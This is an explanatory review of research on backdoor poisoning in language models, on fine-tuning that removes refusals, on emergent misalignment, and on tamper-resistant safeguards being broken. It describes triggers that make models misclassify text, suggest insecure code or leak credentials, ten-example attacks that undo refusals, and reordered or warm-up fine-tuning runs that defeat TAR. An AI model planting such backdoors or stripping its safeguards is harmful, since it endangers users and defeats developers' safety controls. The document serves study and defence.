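If a backdoor needs many poisoned steps, a developer might prevent it by training for less time. Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), using an early instruction-following model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on ten tasks with about 500 examples each and planted 100 mislabelled examples that mentioned James Bond. They wanted the model to judge any text containing that name as positive, even in tasks it had not trained on.

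After ten epochs, the model misjudged 92.8% of the negative test texts that mentioned James Bond. After two epochs, it misjudged only 21.4%, but its validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was worse than stopping early on both measures, since the model misjudged 29.9% of the texts and lost 8.0% in accuracy. Wan and colleagues point out that developers wouldn't know about the poison and would have to guess how much accuracy to give up.

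The model learned the ordinary tasks much faster than the poison, in contrast to the early memorisation that Slack and Al Moubayed observed. Because the poisoned examples still had a high loss after two epochs, Wan and colleagues could use the loss to find them. Deleting the 6.3% of the dataset with the highest loss removed half of the poison. Retraining on the rest cut the attack success rate to 35.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.0%. With a model trained for six epochs, they would have had to delete 53.2% of the dataset to remove half of the poison.

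Longer training does not always strengthen a backdoor. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned code-suggestion models to recommend insecure code in certain situations. In the main experiment, they poisoned 160 of 80,000 Python files and used a batch size of 96, so about 146 of the 833 steps in each epoch included a poisoned file. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's first ten suggestions contained the chosen insecure code. The success rates for one type of vulnerability, in a model with 350 million weights, were as follows.

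| Insecure code in the poisoned files | After 2 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| In working code | 72.5% | 45% |
| In documentation text | 77.5% | 50% |
| In documentation text, with part of it missing | 52.5% | 17.5% |

Each percentage comes from only 40 prompts, but success also generally declined with more epochs in a model with 2.7 billion weights. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the opposite. The decline may have occurred because the trigger was an ordinary programming situation. The clean files probably included the same situation with secure code, so each additional epoch would also have repeated examples that contradicted the poison. By contrast, Wan and colleagues used a film character's name as the trigger, and Souly and colleagues used a phrase that would almost never occur in clean data.

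Aghakhani and colleagues had also found earlier that the percentage of poison matters little. When they doubled the dataset to 160,000 files without adding poison, the attack's average success rate over three epochs fell only from 41.9% to 36.3% when the insecure code was placed in working code, and from 20.4% to 20.0% when part of the code was missing.

### How much clean training removes a backdoor

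A developer may unknowingly fine-tune a model that already has a backdoor on clean data. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argued that this can remove the backdoor, but they tested only image classifiers. In one experiment, 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning reduced attack success from 94.5% to 22.1%. A schedule that repeatedly raised the learning rate to a high value and lowered it again reduced it to 9.6% in three epochs, so larger steps made up for taking far fewer of them. Conventional fine-tuning did not always work when the user had a finished classifier and fine-tuned it only to remove a backdoor.

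Even after a backdoor was successfully removed, a classifier took less training to poison than one that had never had it. Poisoning the cleaned classifier again restored the backdoor to 93.5% success within two epochs, while the other classifier took seven epochs to reach a similar level.

In language models, the amount of clean training needed to remove a backdoor depends heavily on what the clean data contains. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, with a success rate near 100%. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate declined slowly. In a related run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training would lower it by about the same amount. Clean training also made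 that backdoor harder to notice, because the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

Training on German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the unwanted behaviour, was far more effective. In Pythia, 250 steps with eight examples each reduced the success rate almost to zero. That is 2,000 examples, compared with about 1.7 million sequences in the 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining, although the training methods also differed. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. To prepare such data, a defender has to guess what the backdoor does.

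Llama's backdoor faded even without such targeted data. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, its success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 further examples. Souly and colleagues report this as 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32, it would be 3,125 steps.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe, particularly in larger models and those with hidden reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. Souly and colleagues' own removal experiments used supervised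 fine-tuning and mostly smaller models, so their results don't necessarily conflict with those of *Sleeper Agents*.

Whether a backdoor survives further training may also depend on the behaviour it triggers. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors for producing gibberish survived post-training, while those for complying with harmful requests mostly did not. This makes sense if safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests but nothing about gibberish. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a test that separates related clean data from unrelated data by training the model first on a clean version of the poisoned dataset and then on programming and mathematics problems.

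The data a defender uses to repair a model may also be poisoned. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair their code models by removing 4% of the neurons in certain layers and then fine-tuning on 10,000 clean files. The success rate of the attack that places insecure code in plain sight fell from 80% to 55% after ten epochs. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, the rate was still 80% after three epochs and 65% after ten.

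Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked backdoors through longer clean training. They tested models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights acting as software-engineering agents that use tools. A hidden phrase in the code made the agent issue a command that would leak passwords or other credentials. The attack worked on all 100 test prompts before clean training. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of prompts in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Further fine-tuning of the middle model on the same data reduced the success rate but did not remove the backdoor.

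Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, then left these rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That difference could easily be chance, because the test made only one attempt on each of 100 prompts. The backdoored version of the largest model would also look suspicious, because it solved only 20 of 300 benchmark tasks before the clean training, compared with 101 for the original.

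### Why equally successful backdoors fade at different speeds

Two models can both have a backdoor success rate of 100% even if one has learned the backdoor much more firmly. In an invented case with greedy decoding, a model outputs either the backdoor response or a normal one, and the backdoor response has probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), as in the earlier toy calculation. This probability is 95% in a model with *z* = 3 and 99.99% in one with *z* = 9. Both models produce the backdoor response every time, because it is the more likely one. If each training step on clean data lowers *z* by 0.005, the weaker backdoor stops working after 600 steps and the stronger one after 1,800. After 1,000 steps, the success rate would be 0% in the first model and still 100% in the second.

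Clean training may also lower *z* faster in some models than in others. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single clean step with an approximation:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\text{after}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\text{before}) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

Here *L*<sub>bd</sub> measures how badly the model predicts the backdoor response when the trigger is present. *G*<sub>bd</sub> is the gradient of that loss, *G*<sub>clean</sub> is the gradient on the clean data, and η is the learning rate. If the product of the two gradients is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If the product is positive, the clean step strengthens it.

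To test this, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed in the initial loss or in how well the two gradients agreed. Among variants with similar agreement, the success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, backdoors with better agreement generally survived better. An attacker who optimised both properties before releasing the 7-billion-weight model could raise survival from 20% to 74%.

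Zhan and colleagues could not vary strength and agreement entirely independently. The formula is also accurate only for a small step, and the gradients change during training. These changes might help explain a puzzling result from Souly and colleagues, who compared Pythia backdoors planted with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three began with success rates near 100%. One declined faster than another at first, but had the higher success rate after 3,000 clean steps. A difference in initial strength alone would not explain this reversal.

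A model can also continue to recognise a trigger after it has stopped carrying out the attack. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, an open model that they trained to use tools such as email and banking software. Their defender didn't know the original trigger, and so planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore it. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones across 115 experiments. In 15 cases the original survived intact, in 10 it survived partly, and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (These 44 cases are 38% of 115, so the reported 56% seems to leave some runs out.)

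Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. Huang and colleagues had designed the backdoors so that the model announced the trigger before acting, which let them measure recognition separately from action. In some runs, they trained the model to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the harmful action. It then announced that trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. In one model whose original backdoor no longer worked, they still found traces of the old trigger in the activations of the middle layers. Such traces could make a backdoor quicker to restore, as in Sha and colleagues' image classifiers, but Huang and colleagues did not test how many poisoned steps that would take.

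## Why ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals

Removing a model's refusals altogether can take even fewer examples than planting a backdoor. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. One of the models gave fully harmful answers to 1.8% of test requests before fine-tuning and 88.8% afterwards. Both models have long since been superseded, but newer open models have failed in much the same way.

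### Ten examples in five steps

The test consisted of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Each run lasted five epochs. Llama's batch size was ten, so its step counts can be calculated.

| Harmful examples | Llama's steps | Harmfulness rate, Llama | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
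|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 25 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. With 100 examples, changing the number of epochs made little difference, probably because a single epoch already included ten training steps for Llama.

Training length mattered more in a second attack, which used ten examples with no harmful content. The examples trained the model to take on an obedient persona, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from zero to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama's was 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2% at the same points. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore appeared much more resistant than Llama after three epochs, but less resistant after ten.

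Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals. After one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the rate further. More epochs did not necessarily raise it, and Qi and colleagues suspected that an overfitted model becomes worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

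Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ran similar tests on two newer but small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They report the mean harmfulness grade, from 1 to 5, over 520 harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, which takes 25 steps at their settings, raised it from 1.24 to 3.98 in Qwen and from 1.11 to 4.51 in Llama. The same amount of training on 100 school maths questions raised Qwen's score to 3.42 but Llama's only to 1.38. Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, so differences between the models may not explain the gap. With LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on either maths questions or dialogue summaries, marginally below its original 1.11, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

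### A choice between answers the model can already give

Five training steps can't teach a model much. Gekhman and colleagues' model needed up to 50 epochs to learn a set of unfamiliar facts. But a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it, because it learned from an enormous amount of text before its developer trained it to refuse. The obedient-persona attack is good evidence for this. Its ten examples contained no harmful information, so the information in the harmful answers must have come from the models' earlier training.

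Some of the same researchers later argued, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, from before its safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". In Google's Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how sentences with such openings continue, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making these openings likely.

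To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities the two models assign to it. The divergence is zero where the models make identical predictions, and it was much larger at the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

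Qi and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from how models are trained. People who write training examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first token hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

Two later papers refine this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common method of training on preferred and rejected answers with one that introduces the material in stages. The staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, so the depth of a refusal depends partly on how developers train the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations distinguish harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer continues. The signal is strongest when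 researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain the information needed to recognise the harm.

### The first six steps, token by token

Qi and colleagues also measured which parts of an answer change during harmful fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with a batch size of 64. At each token position, they recorded the loss, the size of its gradient, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. The first few tokens had the highest loss at the start of fine-tuning, because the chat model gave a very low probability to compliant openings. These tokens also had the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed the most.

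The attack success rate was 1.5% before training, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps is between three and four passes over the data. The 2023 run with ten examples took five steps at a learning rate 2.5 times as high, but reached only 50%. It had far fewer distinct examples and a smaller batch. As with backdoors, the number of steps times the learning rate does not predict the damage.

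If the first tokens matter so much, protecting them should preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Here *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. (The paper writes the weight with logarithms, but this form is equivalent.) At the start *r* = 1, so *w* = 1 and training proceeds normally. As a token becomes more probable, *w* falls and training changes the token less. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was at the start, these values reduce its gradient to 48%, 2% and 89% of normal, respectively.

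| Attack success rate after fine-tuning on | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained loss | Gemma-1.1, ordinary loss | Gemma-1.1, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient-persona examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor examples, tested with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The constraint did little harm to performance on most useful tasks. The largest loss was on school maths, where Llama reached 37.4% accuracy with the constraint and 41.7% without it. But only a company that runs the fine-tuning can impose the constraint.

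The weight *w* gets smaller but never reaches zero, so the constraint slows the change without stopping it. In the toy calculation for memorised text, a token needed 11 steps to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5. If we multiply each step by *w*, the token needs about 27 steps with β = 0.5 and about 3,070 with β = 2. These counts don't apply to a real model, but they show how a constraint could look almost perfect after a short attack and still fail after a long one.

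Making refusals deeper did not stop harmful fine-tuning from undoing them either. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 artificial examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. Harmful fine-tuning still made the model comply with harmful requests, though in several cases the effect was less severe than before. Shallowness therefore can't be the only reason refusals are so easy to remove.

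### A fourth-power law for data that seem unrelated to safety

Training on maths questions can weaken a model's refusals, which is more surprising than the same effect from compliant answers to harmful requests. A model has billions of weights, so if only a few directions of change affect safety, training on an unrelated task should mostly miss them. Springer and colleagues argue that training can start out missing these directions and then curve towards them.

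They define safety loss as the average fall in the log-probability of ideal safe answers. For a small change *d* in the weights, it is approximately

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F\, d$$

The Fisher information matrix *F* describes how strongly a small change to the model's weights in each direction alters its predictions on safety data. The few directions with large eigenvalues form the sensitive subspace, where a small movement does a lot of damage, far more than an equal movement elsewhere.

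An invented model with two weights, *x* and *s*, shows how the path can bend. Only *s* affects safety, and the safety loss is *s*²/2. Suppose that the fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -x - xs$$

and that both weights start at zero. At that point, only a change in *x* reduces *L*, so training leaves *s* alone. As soon as *x* is positive, though, the term *xs* means that raising *s* reduces *L* as well. In continuous gradient descent, *s* rises at rate *x*, and *x* initially rises at a rate close to 1. After a short time *t*, we have *x* ≈ *t* and *s* ≈ *t*²/2, so the safety loss is about *t*⁴/8. At *t* = 0.1 it is about 0.0000125, and at *t* = 0.2 it is about 0.0002, which is 16 times as much.

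Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern for a general model under three conditions. A small set of directions has to account for nearly all the safety damage. The fine-tuning gradient has to point almost entirely away from them at the start, with a component of at most ε in the sensitive subspace. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss has to turn the path towards them at a rate of at least γ. The movement into the sensitive subspace, weighted by how much damage it does, is then at least

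$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

where the last term is an error that grows no faster than the cube of *t*. If the first term dominates, half the square of this distance gives a safety loss of at least about γ²*t*⁴/8. This is a lower bound. Doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16, but the actual loss could grow faster.

The result holds only for a short interval of training time, whose length the paper does not estimate. The time *t* must exceed about 2ε/γ for the curvature to outweigh the small initial gradient, but stay small enough for the cubic error to be negligible. The theory also assumes a smooth loss, continuous gradient descent, and a starting model that already gives ideal safe answers, though the last assumption can be weakened. Another version allows the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, but only if the curvature has a stronger effect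 than the rotation.

With plain gradient descent and a small constant learning rate, time *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling the steps doubles *t*. During a warm-up that raises the learning rate steadily from zero, *t* grows with the square of the number of steps, and doubling the steps would multiply the bound by 256. The theory does not cover the Adam optimizer.

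The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term proportional to *t*³ from a bound proportional to *t*⁴, but *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is close to zero. At *t* = 0.1, for example, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001. Unless the error is much smaller than the proof allows, the lower bound is negative and therefore useless. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, which a real model's is not.

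Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law applies to data that start out almost unrelated to safety. The gradient of the ten harmful examples points into the sensitive subspace at once, so the movement is proportional to *t* and the safety loss to *t*². Doubling the time therefore quadruples the loss instead of multiplying it by sixteen, but the damage begins sooner, because *t*² is much larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. In the six-step attack on Llama, the success rate rose by 20.9 percentage points in the first two steps and by 74.9 in the first four, about 3.6 times as much. That is close to a quadrupling, but it is weak evidence for the square law, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and so could not have risen sixteenfold.

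The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* support parts of the theory. The eigenvalues of an approximate Fisher matrix fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this measure was higher for harmful data and for bad financial or medical advice than for ordinary data. It did not clearly distinguish ordinary data from a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that other researchers had selected because they damage safety. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness at all. The fourth-power prediction remains untested because the researchers did not measure γ, which they considered too computationally demanding, or track safety loss over training time.

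### Abrupt change in emergent misalignment

Other research has reported sudden changes during fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training changes behaviour broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) suggests that the behaviour spreads because a model stores many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens harmful features close to it.

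Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergently misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Their responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same, with no strong effect on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a very small LoRA adapter (rank 1) and, according to Rao and colleagues, reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this transition by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, saving the model every five steps. They state a batch size of two, but each step probably used eight examples, because they equate five steps with 40 examples and each phase took about 700 steps for 6,000 examples.

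They found no clear spike in the size of the gradient apart from one near step 200, which they regard as spurious. In the rank-1 run, the LoRA weights also suddenly changed direction near step 200 of the first phase, the only phase that began with a model that had not yet been through any of this fine-tuning. This sudden change did not appear in the later phases. Across training, these internal signals did not consistently match the model's behaviour, which weakens the case for a general transition but doesn't rule out the original one.

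The data also affected how quickly behaviour changed. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time. The number of steps needed to realign a model may therefore depend on something as superficial as answer length.

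Other evidence points to gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, mostly with 32 billion weights, on various narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. Different learning-rate schedules did not produce meaningfully safer models at the same loss. This shows that misalignment depends on what a model has learned rather than on the number of training steps. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment could change smoothly with loss but suddenly when plotted against steps.

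### How smooth change can look like a jump

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the overall behaviour of a large system. Physicists detect one by tracking an order parameter, a quantity that differs between the phases. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of water, whose density jumps at the boiling point. It is less obvious which quantity to track in a language model, and some common measures can show a jump even when the model changes gradually.

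Rao and colleagues, for instance, counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A drop in alignment from 90 to 31 therefore doesn't change an answer's category, but a further drop to 29 does if the answer is coherent enough. Greedy decoding also imposes a threshold, as it did with memorised text.

Suppose that some underlying damage grows as (*n*/100)⁴, where *n* is the number of training steps, and that each test prompt gets a harmful answer once the damage passes that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 1, no prompt gets a harmful answer before step 75. By step 90 about half of them do, and by step 100 all of them do. A researcher who tested the model every 25 steps would record 0%, 0%, 2% and 100%, although the damage had grown smoothly.

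A smooth law is therefore compatible with an apparent jump. However, the fourth-power law can't show that every reported jump comes from a threshold, because it covers only a short interval near the start of training and describes the probability of ideal safe answers. A change near step 200 may lie well outside that interval, and the tests for emergent misalignment score answers to harmless questions. Recording a continuous quantity at every step, such as the log-probability of a safe answer, would help distinguish a threshold effect from a real transition, because the threshold effect would appear as a gradual curve while a real transition would stay sharp.

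## A safeguard said to last 5,000 steps, and its re-testing

A chat model's refusals can disappear within five training steps, so several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive much longer fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and reported that it withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). Three of these attacks came from the original test, and the main change was to repeat each one with the training data in a different order.

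### Scrambling first, then simulated attacks

TAR is mainly meant to keep a model from supplying hazardous knowledge, even after an attacker fine-tunes it on texts about the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights, and made separate versions to block knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Each version needed a forget set of texts close to the hazardous subject and a retain set of texts that the model should still handle well.

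The first stage, Random Mapping, scrambles the model's representations of the forget set. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, *h*. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random list of the same length, *r*, and trains the model to minimise

$$1 - \left|\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}\right| + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between *h* and *r*, and its absolute value is 1 when they lie along the same line. Training therefore pushes the representations of hazardous text towards noise. The second term is the ordinary loss on the retain set, which preserves the model's other abilities.

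The second stage trains the scrambled model against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack is working at points along the way. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would work less well. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

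Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 is the average over different attacks. The retain loss in this stage also penalises changes to the model's representations of harmless text. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ<sub>TR</sub> to 4 and λ<sub>retain</sub> to 1, so resistance counts four times as much as ordinary performance.

*L*<sub>TR</sub> is the negative of the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text:

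$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is highest when every possible next token is equally probable. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is ln 128,256, or about 11.76 nats. If the defence works perfectly, the attacked model can only guess the next token at random.

An older method by Henderson and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss instead of entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low in the later ones. When they maximised entropy, the defence eventually worked at all 64 steps.

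Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how a small change in the original weights affects the result of 64 further updates, which is impractical for a model of this size. TAR approximates it by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight. Even so, 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 simulated attack steps.

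Tamirisa and colleagues also tested each of the two stages on its own. In this table, general knowledge means accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, excluding those related to biological hazards.

| Version of the model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Scrambling only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
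| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Both stages | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Scrambling alone brought the model's accuracy close to the 25% expected from random guessing, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. Only the combination kept the average low after attacks, and it reduced general knowledge by about 12 percentage points.

### Twenty-eight attacks in the original test

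Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity version in 28 ways, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning method. Of these attacks, 26 lasted 1,000 steps and two lasted 5,000. The two longer attacks used texts that were absent from the defence's training data. Their batch size was 64, so each processed 320,000 examples, about 12 times as many as the 3,375-step attack by Zloczower and colleagues.

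The average of 31.3% after these attacks was better than the results of four other methods of removing knowledge, which ended between 57% and 60%. But Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR failed against the two attacks that used LoRA, and expected that later work could easily fix this.

An average hides such failures. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it fully to 70.5%, the average would be only about 28%. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, so the average mostly reflects one kind of attack. They argue that a security test should emphasise the worst result, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

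The simulated attacks were even more alike. For the biosecurity version, all six kinds used full fine-tuning, the same optimizer, the same batch size and no warm-up. A defence trained on 64 steps of these attacks held up against many attacks of 1,000 steps, so it generalised to longer training, but not to LoRA.

An earlier version of TAR was similarly vulnerable to attacks that used both harmless and hazardous text in the same run. One such attack raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 63.9%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulations, accuracy after the 1,000-step attack was only 24.7%. Developers could therefore train the defence to resist a particular method if they anticipated it.

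### The same attacks with the data in a different order

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, using the original attack code with small corrections. They ran three of the original full fine-tuning attacks, each 1,000 steps long. They repeated each attack five times with different random seeds, which determined the order of the training examples.

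The defended model started with about 25% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. In the original test, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. These results fell within the range of the five new runs, so the original measurements were reproducible. But the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a model could score 45% through a habit of that kind, but not above 60%.

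A defender can't control the order in which an attacker shuffles the data, and an attacker can try many orders. If a single run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each run had a 30% chance of success, an invented figure, an attacker who made five runs would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Five runs of 1,000 steps take about as much computing as one run of 5,000 steps at the same batch size. A defence could therefore withstand a single 5,000-step attack and still fail against an attacker who split the same number of steps into five runs.

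The attacks generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues repeated them with standard fine-tuning software. The researchers also reproduced the safeguard's failure against LoRA.

### Why a long attack could achieve so little

To find out how TAR stopped some attacks, Qi and colleagues examined the loss and gradients during training. In the failed attacks, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, and that the attacker spent the rest of the run training it in that state.

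They tested this explanation with an attack of the same length on the same data, but with a training schedule that kept the early updates small. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. This attack consistently restored most of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The safeguard hindered training mainly at the start, and an attacker who got past that stage did not need more steps.

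Measurements by Tamirisa and colleagues are consistent with a broken model. In one of their 1,000-step attacks, the loss on hazardous biology texts stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7 nats. A loss of 7 nats means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of *e*<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.1%. A model that only lacked knowledge of biology would do far better, because much of any biology text is ordinary words and grammar.

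They also acknowledge that whenever an attacked model still scored low on hazardous questions, it scored low on general ones too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. This is reasonable, since a wrecked model is of little use to anyone planning harm, but the attacker still has the original download and can start again with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary user might also wreck the model by accident if some of their fine-tuning data resembled the forget set.

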